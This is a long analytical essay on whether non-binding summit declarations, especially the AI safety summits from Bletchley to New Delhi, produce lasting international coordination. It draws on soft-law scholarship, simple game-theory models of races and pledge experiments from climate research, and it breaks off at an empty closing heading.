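# Whether non-binding summit declarations produce durable international coordination

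## The claim and how to test it

Governments often end a summit by endorsing a declaration that sets out shared aims but is not legally binding. Diplomats have used declarations on subjects from human rights to forests and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about what these texts achieve. Some see them as a poor substitute for a treaty, while others see them as a first step towards one, or as a way of cooperating that works well enough without one.

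There have been four main AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). In Seoul, in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement. In New Delhi, in February 2026, more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration of broad principles. The legal survey in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers all four summits and identifies only one binding international AI instrument, a Council of Europe treaty negotiated separately. Governments have continued to issue declarations since, most recently the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*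 (2026), which the Dutch government published in November.

### The view that the pledges were always weak

Critics have made this complaint since the first summit, at Bletchley. That week, The Next Web reported critics' claims that the declaration would have no real impact and that big technology companies had manipulated it. A year later, Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, called on governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. After New Delhi, Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges are no substitute for regulation that can prevent rights violations and give victims a remedy, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, the French safety group CeSIA responded that it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported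 in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The critics give four reasons: a government that ignores a declaration faces no sanction, the wording is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, nobody has the job of monitoring, and leaving is easy. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports much of this. Its endorsers "resolve" four times to cooperate or to support something, and they qualify their plans five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Their central undertaking on frontier AI is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They set no targets, name no body to review progress, and give a date only for another meeting, in 2024.

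Exit was just as easy. The United States and the United Kingdom had both endorsed the Bletchley text, and fifteen months later they simply left their names off the Paris one, with nothing to withdraw from. (The British government's explanation was itself a complaint about vagueness. Its spokesperson, whom Taipei Times (2025) quoted, found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in the statement.)

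The critics' best argument is probably the one about incentives, which underlies all four reasons. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes AI safety as a collective action problem in which each country gains when the others show restraint, and gains more if it shows none itself. A promise that countries can break without penalty does not change those incentives. The legal scholars Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue more formally in *International Soft Law* that a state loses more by breaking a binding rule, through damage to its reputation, retaliation or other states ceasing to comply in turn, so binding rules have more "compliance pull". They do not conclude that states should always prefer treaties, because those same penalties leave both sides worse off when a breach does happen.

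Some critics of the AI summits put little of the blame on the declarations being non-binding. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) sharply criticises "limited, non-binding, principles-based efforts", but it also calls a global AI treaty a distant dream and attributes the problems to overcrowded agendas and US-China rivalry. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, object mainly to corporate influence and the sidelining of civil society. A treaty conference could have all of these problems, so the claim to test is the narrower one that the pledges were inevitably weak because they were non-binding.

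### The view that the summits achieved something

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published shortly before the Paris summit. They credit Bletchley and Seoul with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, the company commitments, an international scientific report on AI risks, and national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models.

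They also offer an account of how a non-binding series could produce such things. In their account, the series filled a gap, because no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. It met regularly, so one meeting could set a deadline for the next, as when companies promised in Seoul to present their risk management frameworks in Paris. The presence of heads of state also gave safety teams inside the companies more influence. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) adds that the organisers aimed for practical deliverables and never set out to write binding standards, so the absence of a treaty is a poor measure of failure.

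This defence also has a weakness, because a list of outputs does not show whether the summits caused them. Companies with safety teams might have published safety policies anyway, and governments alarmed by the models of 2023 might have set up institutes without a declaration. The memo also drew on a workshop that included representatives of the earlier summits' organisers, so it was well informed but had little distance from the summits.

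The two camps overlap. One of the memo's lead authors, Charles Martinet, was affiliated with CeSIA, the group that later found the Paris Call toothless. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, welcomed the first summit's text as "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), pointing to the international consensus on frontier risks. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), he called the draft Paris statement "bereft of firm commitments". Neither text was binding, so legal form alone cannot explain why his verdict changed.

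### What makes a text binding

A text binds states if they intended it to. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to clarify and develop international law, provisionally adopted draft conclusions on the subject in 2026. Santalova (2026) sets out the wording in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The Commission defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not, as such, create rights or obligations under international law. A declaration in the text that it does not bind the participants is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound. If the text contains no such declaration, lawyers weigh all the other signs of intention together, case by case.

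A document's title does little to settle whether it is legally binding. Fife (2026), introducing the drafting committee's work in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, noted that a document labelled "memorandum of understanding" still needs the full analysis. The International Court of Justice once held that an exchange of diplomatic notes involving Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia was a treaty, though Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, regards such hard cases as highly unusual. The Bletchley Declaration is not a hard case, because its endorsers used aspirational language and provided for no ratification or entry into force. The Seoul company commitments fall outside the Commission's definition because its drafters left out private entities.

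Most lawyers use "soft law" to mean written norms like these, which have no legal force but that states intend to guide conduct. A minority use the term for vague obligations, even those in a treaty. Some cases are hard to classify. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, an arms control treaty that the American president signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified. The United States disavowed any legal obligation, but for several years both superpowers followed the treaty's rules, each on condition that the other did.

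Legal force does give states extra remedies. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that a state in breach of a treaty owes reparation, and that the injured state may respond with measures such as withdrawing trade concessions. Under a declaration, states can only criticise and apply political pressure. But the paper also observes that virtually no international institution has a coercive authority above it. Treaties are also often easy to leave. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and many other treaties require only notice. So two of the critics' four reasons, missing sanctions and easy exit, also apply to many treaties.

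The other two, vagueness and missing monitoring, do not depend on legal force. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a treaty, but its parties worded most of their commitments generally, even as exhortations. Agenda 21, the plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is explicitly non-binding but sets out detailed norms on numerous issues. In Seoul, AI companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance, which is far more exact than anything in the Bletchley text. Exact wording did not guarantee that they kept their word, but it did make failures countable: *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their commitment to publish a safety framework.

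Raustiala cites a suggestion by the lawyer Dinah Shelton that states will sometimes accept monitoring under a non-binding text when they would refuse it in a treaty.

### Compliance is not the same as effect

Abbott and colleagues use a speed limit example to show that an exact rule does not always constrain people more than a loose one. Suppose drivers on a road normally drive at 50 miles an hour. They would all comply with a limit of 55 without changing their speed. A sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if that is what they take "slowly" to mean. The example also helps separate three ideas that people debating summits tend to confuse.

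Compliance means conduct that matches the text. Effectiveness means that the text changes conduct or outcomes from what they would have been without it. Depth is how far a commitment departs from what a state would have done anyway. The 55 limit on this road has no depth. Raustiala likewise concludes that a shallow agreement between states is ineffective even if everyone complies. The one exception, which matters for AI, is that a promise to carry on as before can still have an effect if it prevents later backsliding.

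Compliance rates cannot settle whether non-binding declarations produce durable coordination. Governments hesitate to make legal commitments they may be unable to honour, as the political scientist Beth Simmons has argued, so the promises they put in treaties are ones they already expect to keep. If states comply with treaties more than with declarations, some of the gap, perhaps most of it, may be a selection effect, reflecting which promises governments chose to put in a treaty.

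### Four tests

A fair test of a declaration has to look past both its legal form and its compliance record. Four questions do most of the work:

- Did conduct change beyond what would have happened anyway? A safety policy that a company was already drafting before Seoul is no achievement of Seoul. Useful evidence includes comparisons with those who did not sign, and records of what the signatories had planned beforehand.
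- Did institutions persist? A scientific panel or a regular review can outlast the enthusiasm of the government that hosted the summit. The AI series began with no permanent secretariat and, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, relied heavily on each host.
- Did binding rules follow? The usual name for this is hardening, the passage of a non-binding commitment into a treaty or into domestic law.
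- Did cooperation survive the loss of a major participant, whether through a change of government, a refusal to sign or an outright exit?

The first and last questions matter most because together they come close to defining durable coordination, which is joint conduct that goes beyond what each party would do alone and continues after an important party leaves. Institutions and binding rules are means to that end. An institute can survive for decades and do very little, and a government can write into law what it would have done anyway.

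The fourth question needs particular care with AI, because a signature is weak evidence of cooperation. The United States did not sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later. That might mean cooperation had recovered, or equally that the second text was less demanding. DFRLab notes that the New Delhi declaration contained no specific commitments to enforceable safety standards and avoided the geopolitical tensions around AI.

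The claim that non-binding declarations are always weak is universal, so one clear case of a declaration that changed conduct and lasted would refute it. That case would not show that AI pledges will do the same, since its subject may have had cheaper solutions, less political opposition or fewer powerful companies with money at stake.

### Why a later treaty proves little

Hardening is the easiest of the four to observe and also the easiest to misread. The standard success story is the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was followed in 1966 by the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant spells out ideas that the declaration only sketched, so the declaration probably had some influence. Abbott and colleagues offer plausible mechanisms, arguing that declarations can shape what states do and expect of one another, and can weaken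 later objections to a harder agreement. Still, Raustiala writes only that the choice of a treaty may partly reflect the earlier declaration.

The caution is sensible, because a declaration can precede a treaty without causing it. Public alarm might produce a declaration quickly and a treaty slowly. Governments that already want a treaty may issue a declaration while they negotiate, and the declaration then does more to announce the treaty than to bring it about. A declaration might even delay a treaty by letting governments appear to be acting. Tracing successful treaties back to earlier declarations also misses the declarations that no treaty followed.

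Better evidence would be a specific link between the declaration and a later treaty. For example, negotiators might copy the declaration's wording or build on a body it created, or governments that had opposed binding rules might change their position after taking part in the non-binding process. The best evidence would be a similar problem on which governments issued no declaration and no treaty followed, but such cases are rare.

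A treaty that follows a summit did not necessarily result from it. The Council of Europe opened the one binding AI treaty, its convention on AI, for signature in September 2024, ten months after the Bletchley summit, but negotiators were working on it before the summit met. An opinion piece about Bletchley in PoliticsHome already complained that some states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, were pushing to weaken the draft by excluding the private sector.

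## Why governments choose non-binding pledges

Summit declarations are a small part of governments' use of non-binding agreements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built the first databases of the non-binding agreements that the United States makes with other governments. They collected more than 800 joint statements and more than 2,400 formal agreements, partly through freedom of information requests to over twenty federal agencies. Between 1989 and 2016, the United States made fewer binding agreements and more non-binding ones, and by the end of the period the non-binding agreements were starting to outnumber the binding ones.

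Their count of non-binding agreements is surely too low, because many never become public. The growth may look steeper than it was, since agencies' older records are harder to find. But nearly all the officials they interviewed said their agencies relied on such agreements more than before. Lawyers and officials in other countries mostly described the same trend. A Mexican respondent reported that 70% of the agreements the foreign ministry reviews are now non-binding.

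Most of these agreements are fairly routine. More than half of the formal ones provide for cooperation between regulators, and more than half provide for exchanging information, so either side can stop if the other does. The agreements show that governments find the non-binding form useful, but they are poor evidence on whether it can keep a government from doing something it badly wants to do, which is what critics of the AI declarations doubt.

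### Speed, secrecy and ratification

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the standard list of reasons in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). Governments use informal agreements to avoid formal and visible pledges, to get around ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to remain able to change or abandon the deal. They use them even for major issues, and Lipson points out that the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement.

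Speed and the difficulty of ratification explain the use of summit declarations much better than secrecy does, since leaders issue them in order to be seen agreeing. Governments usually release joint statements during a meeting or as it ends, as Bradley and colleagues observe, which leaves no time for a legislature to approve anything. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes non-binding agreements with a Colombian agency because, according to a Commission official, the agency needs approval from Colombia's highest authority before it can sign a binding one.

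When a government skips ratification, other governments learn much less about how much support a commitment has at home, because they have only a minister's signature to go on instead of a public debate and a vote. Some governments care enough about this to insist on a treaty. President George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, who held out for a binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed.

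Haste can also produce a text that the parties read differently. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for US-Soviet relations. Lipson describes it as vague and says it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called parts of it "a pseudoagreement".

### Sovereignty, uncertainty and the cost of a breach

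Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat legal force as a matter of degree. In their account, governments can soften an agreement by weakening the obligation, making the wording less precise, or giving less authority to a court or other third party. Softer agreements are easier to reach and take away less national sovereignty. They also help governments with different aims compromise, and let governments act before they understand a problem well. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency described a more ordinary uncertainty to Bradley and colleagues, saying the agency prefers non-binding agreements because it might lose the funding to carry them out.

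Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations, which overlap with these but are more exact about when a government should prefer soft law:

- Coordination. Sometimes the parties only need to settle on the same rule, and none of them would gain by departing from it afterwards. Any clear text will do, and a non-binding one may take less paperwork.
- Loss avoidance. A treaty deters some breaches, but the penalties for the remaining ones are a pure loss, unlike damages for a broken contract, which the injured company receives. States should choose soft law when that added loss outweighs the benefit of deterring more breaches.
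- Delegation. States sometimes break a rule to exploit their partners, and sometimes to push everyone towards a better rule. If the parties expect the rule to go out of date, they may want to make departures of the latter kind cheap, even though exploitation becomes cheaper too.
- International common law. States set up courts and organisations whose interpretations of a treaty do not formally bind anyone outside the particular dispute but still shape what everyone expects. Governments that want closer cooperation can use such bodies to go further than every state would have agreed to in a negotiation.

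Of the four explanations, delegation seems the most persuasive for AI, because a treaty written around the models of 2023 would have needed rewriting within a year or two. The coordination explanation fits technical matters such as common methods for testing models, but not promises to hold back a profitable or militarily useful system, which a government may well gain by breaking.

### A worked example

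A small game makes that difference precise. Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each must decide whether to restrain itself or race. The invented numbers below show what one state gets in each case.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain, but restraint is risky because a state that restrains alone gets nothing. If the other state restrains with probability p, restraint yields 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing yields 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

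A state that sees an even chance of the other side showing restraint will race, since racing is worth 2.5 to it and restraint only 2. If its estimate rises to three-quarters, it will show restraint, since restraint is now worth 3 and racing 2.75, even though no penalty has changed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a declaration could be enough to produce restraint in it, provided that the declaration raises trust.

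Even a state that plans to race has a reason to sign, because it would like the other state to show restraint, which raises its own payoff from 2 to 3. Visible early steps, such as letting outsiders inspect a facility, are probably more convincing than a signature.

Now suppose that a state racing alone gets 5, perhaps because the technology brings a lasting military lead. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth 4p, so the gain from choosing restraint over racing is p − 2, which is negative for every possible p. Even a state that is certain of the other's restraint prefers to race, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the states play only once, trust will not help. A treaty would help only if breaking it brought a penalty. A penalty of 2 for racing alone, through lost reputation or retaliation, would bring the 5 back to 3 and leave the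 states with the easier problem of trust.

States usually face such choices repeatedly, and repetition can deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose that each state holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races forever, and that cheating takes k rounds to discover. Let the discount factor d be the value today of one point in the next round, so that a patient government might have d = 0.9 and an impatient one d = 0.2.

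A player who cheats gets 5 points a round instead of 4 for k rounds, then 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If a point next round is worth d points today, then one point in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − d) today. If the points start only after k rounds, they are worth d^k/(1 − d). The gains from cheating are therefore worth (1 − d^k)/(1 − d) and the losses 2d^k/(1 − d). Cheating brings no net gain if 2d^k ≥ 1 − d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

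If governments detect cheating after one round, d has to be at least 0.33, so even rather impatient governments will cooperate. If detection takes four rounds, d has to be at least 0.76. A government with a d of 0.6 would keep its word if the others could detect cheating within two rounds (0.6² is 0.36, above the 0.33 threshold) but not if they needed three (0.6³ is 0.22).

In this model, cooperation depends on how quickly violations are detected, whatever the legal status of the text. A declaration that sets up regular inspections could therefore sustain cooperation where a treaty without them would fail. AI could be a hard case because a government that expects the next year or two of the race to settle everything puts little value on later rounds. Fast detection helps much less when that value, d, is close to zero.

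The example leaves a lot out. With many states, for instance, going back to racing also punishes those that kept their promise, so the threat may not be believable. Laboratory experiments can test how closely real people behave as such models predict.

### Are kept promises just easy promises?

In the early 1990s a group of scholars argued that states mostly keep their treaties, even with very little enforcement. They became known as the managerial school because they wanted to manage breaches through technical help, clearer rules and more openness, and saw little use for punishment. If they are right, a declaration's lack of sanctions matters much less than critics suppose.

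Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. The member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, hears about the same number of wrong notes in each, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, so high compliance may show only that the commitments were shallow.

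Their model is a version of the repeated game above, with tariffs in place of a race. Two states start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits to both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. With a discount factor of 0.95, a threat to suspend the deal for two rounds is enough to protect a 5% cut. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%, which requires a threat to end cooperation permanently.

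The paper's historical evidence is suggestive but far from a clean test. The first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. The later agreement, SALT II, allowed total warheads to rise by 50 to 70%. In trade, enforcement became stronger as agreements became deeper. Before the World Trade Organization, a state that lost a dispute could veto retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the WTO, they also made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.

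Oil tankers are perhaps the best case, because governments tried two sets of rules on the same problem. From 1954 to 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and actual discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credited openness for this. Downs and colleagues reply that openness worked because operators who were caught now faced a real cost.

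However, the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, and START reduced American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the weapons no longer existed. That is reasonable, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but complain that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose.

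### The managerial answer

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the leading statement of the managerial view, appeared three years before this criticism but contains much of a reply to it. Chayes and Chayes never claimed that high compliance proves a treaty effective. They gave the example of whaling, where states fully respected the quotas but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. They also doubted that anyone could measure the overall rate of compliance. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine these into a single rate.

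They disagree more deeply about whether governments know their interests before they negotiate. In the game above, each state knows its payoffs from the start. Chayes and Chayes see negotiation as a process in which governments find out what they want and sometimes change their minds. Departments with different concerns have to agree on a national position, which forces them to think about the longer term. Afterwards officials follow the agreed rule by habit, because weighing the pros and cons again every week would take a lot of work, and any official who proposes an open breach has to persuade everyone else. On this view, an agreement that sets out only general aims can then build consensus for more specific rules.

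Some treaties may work by building habits through a slow process of consultation. This probably applies less well to declarations, because governments often choose the non-binding form to avoid that process. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that review of a draft consists of an email to the State Department and an email back, perhaps with advice to change "shall" to "intend to". Summit declarations on AI involve more senior people, but they may not change the routines of the ministries and companies that do the work.

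Both sides could accept a test of whether commitments deepen over time. The managerial school would expect them to deepen as the parties learn and their interests change, while Downs and colleagues would expect them to stay shallow until someone adds enforcement, unless technology or prices remove the temptation to defect. Statistical studies that compare legal forms face the same selection effect.

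### When soft law works against hard law

Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that a declaration can do harm, whereas both camps tend to assume that it either helps or does nothing. In their account, states unhappy with an existing treaty may promote a non-binding text to weaken it. A government that cannot get the treaty amended can obtain a declaration of different principles in a friendlier forum, then cite it whenever someone invokes the treaty. Their main case is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side favoured different international rules.

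Powerful states are likely to use non-binding pledges, a form of soft law, against a treaty when they disagree, especially about who will bear the costs. When they agree, soft law is more likely to support a treaty or prepare the way for one. Weaker states can also use soft law against a deal among the powerful, and they tend to settle for it because they lack the support to get anything stronger.

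Treaty rules become less certain as rival principles accumulate around them, and voluntary forums become less informal once their output starts to matter elsewhere. Bradley and colleagues note that investment tribunals, for example, sometimes use non-binding texts to fill gaps in treaties. Delegates who know this could happen have a reason to stop sharing information freely and to bargain over every word.

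Non-binding declarations could undermine binding treaties, but AI has only one binding international treaty, so rival declarations may be the greater danger for now. If the United States and China each promoted their own principles, a company or a smaller state could choose the less demanding set. A declaration that both countries endorse avoids this, though they may have to leave out nearly everything they disagree about.

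### Routes from a declaration to a binding rule

A non-binding declaration could lead to firmer commitments in at least five ways: repeated review, shared science, a leading group of states, draft treaty text, and domestic law. These can work together, but none happens automatically.

Review exposes cheating sooner and gives the parties experience of one another. An official in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice called its non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises". The official said that the division tends to use them with countries such as China, India and Russia, where the relationship is less developed, and that a binding agreement might follow. Financial commitments can also grow in steps. In 1997 the US Department of Defense pledged $10 million towards converting Russian reactors that produced plutonium, in an agreement that Bradley and colleagues class as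 non-binding. By January 2000 two amendments had raised the sum to $80.8 million.

Research can change the payoffs. In the worked example, a state that gets 5 from racing alone will always race. If research convinces it that the technology would probably escape its control, and it lowers that value to 3, it will hold back once it trusts the other state enough. Governments may accept a joint scientific panel before they accept any limits, because the panel commits them to nothing. Research could also persuade a government that the lead is worth more than it had thought.

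Downs and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group, admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that the members can set a higher standard and enforce it. Others may join once the arrangement has worked. Downs and colleagues are unsure how often states really have to choose between depth and wide membership. For AI, a smaller group cannot do much about a race if one of the main competitors stays outside.

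Declarations can also give treaty negotiators wording and a mandate. Bradley and colleagues cite two declarations on the Baltic Sea, from 1988 and 1992, that "paved the way" for a binding convention on its marine environment. The 1988 declaration is the more interesting example, because the convention also dates from 1992 and the later declaration can hardly have done much to bring it about.

Domestic law is the quickest way to carry out a non-binding pledge, because a government can use it without waiting for anyone else. The Obama administration could not get the Iran deal through Congress as a treaty, but Congress had already given the president power to waive sanctions, so the administration used that power to carry out the American side of the deal as a non-binding agreement. It also used regulations under existing statutes to meet its climate pledge. The UN Security Council wrote the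 Iran deal into a resolution, but the deal was still not secure, because a later president could stop waiving the sanctions without a vote in Congress. The United States left the deal in 2018.

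## Experiments with unenforced pledges

Experimenters can avoid the selection effect by choosing at random which groups of players make pledges. They give the other groups no chance to pledge, then compare the results. If the groups with pledges do better by more than chance would explain, the pledges are the cause. However, the players are mostly students, playing for a few tens of euros at most.

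### Paying into a common fund

Many of these experiments use a threshold public goods game. Each player starts with some money and can pay part of it into a common fund. If the fund reaches a target, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all risk losing that money, including those who paid their share.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students play a game in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed less than €120 in total, it had a 50% chance of losing all the money its members had left.

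In the basic version, the computer paid €2 for each player in each of the first three rounds, which left everyone with €34. If all the players kept paying €2 a round, each finished with a guaranteed €20, whereas if they all stopped, each had a 50% chance of keeping €34, worth €17 on average. No player gains by changing course alone in either case, so the difficulty is whether the players trust one another to keep paying, as in the milder version of the two-state race.

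Half the groups could announce what they planned to pay after rounds three and seven. Everyone knew the announcements were not binding. The experimenters also made half the groups unequal by having the computer take €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. The table shows how many groups reached the target.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
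| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues write that communication increased success "dramatically", which seems too strong for a sample of ten groups per treatment. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The effect of inequality is also uncertain. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in success between groups with equal and unequal wealth.

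Players mostly kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, the equal groups pledged an average of €29.6 and paid €30, and the unequal groups pledged €32.6 and paid €31.8. In the first free round, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later reached the target and €2.06 in groups that did not. This fits the idea that visible early payments build trust, but the experimenters did not assign early generosity at random, and groups with generous members would probably have done better anyway.

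### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could give up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each chip given returned €0.05 to every player. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before giving any chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither figure was binding.

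Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown figures after everyone had contributed.

| What players knew exactly | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total paid | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
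| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but paid about half as much. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98% paid at least what they had pledged, while around four-fifths of the others paid less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

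Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players each give 15. If the tenth player also gives 15, those chips cost €6 and return €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. Giving nothing saves the €5.25 but causes the €15 loss. A selfish player who expects the others to keep their pledges will therefore keep their own.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and each player also receives the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 but brings each of the ten players only €0.20, or €2 in total. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player does best by leaving the expensive chips to others, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

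A little uncertainty does not have this effect. If the possible thresholds span R chips, an expensive chip pays for itself when 15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, so R must be about 16 or less, compared with 100 in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups on either side of such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it. Shared research intended to strengthen weak pledges might therefore narrow the uncertainty a great deal without changing anyone's conduct, and then a modest further advance could change that conduct a lot.

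Even when the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single player gave far less than promised. Selfishness does not fully explain the results, since groups facing an unknown threshold still gave nearly 80 chips when the theory predicted none. The most common choice in those groups was ten chips, the maximum a player could give without buying any expensive ones.

All forty groups made pledges, so the experiment isolates the effect of uncertainty and cannot show what pledges add. For AI it is still discouraging. Nobody has established at what level of capability a model becomes catastrophically dangerous, so AI pledges probably resemble the games with an unknown threshold. (The risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments do not change this, because companies choose those for themselves.)

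### Whether review raises contributions

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change added regular review to national pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple form of this arrangement with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose €20 per player, and the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. The players set a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed chips in two stages.

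Some groups had no review. In the rest, the players graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6 after the pledges, between the two payments, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Review raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Players who expected a review after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher, and they also pledged more. Contributions did not rise significantly in any version. The largest increase, 19%, came with the review at the end and lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. That reduction would be valuable if real, and with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Players received the grade from this review after their last contribution, so any benefit must have come from expecting it.

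The timing of the grading also changed what players rewarded. Right after the pledges, they gave better grades for higher pledges because they had no other information. Between the payments, they considered only what each player had already paid. At the end, a high pledge lowered a player's grade, because many players who had pledged a lot had paid little. A summit where governments welcome one another's announcements most resembles the earliest review, when players rewarded high pledges.

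One or two free riders did a lot of damage to a group. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The eleven best groups had almost none, while the six worst averaged 1.66 per group, and players who saw others holding back then cut their own contributions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* supports this with a similar game experiment, in which communication between players improved results but genuine free riders ignored it.

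Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation*, tested pledge and review as a way to increase contributions, and also the effect of starting with an easier problem. Neither improved cooperation, and the easier start did not build greater trust. This counts against the theory that shallow commitments deepen over many rounds as the parties get used to working together, though Cherry and colleagues think pledge and review can act as a safeguard.

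### Promises that players kept without changing course

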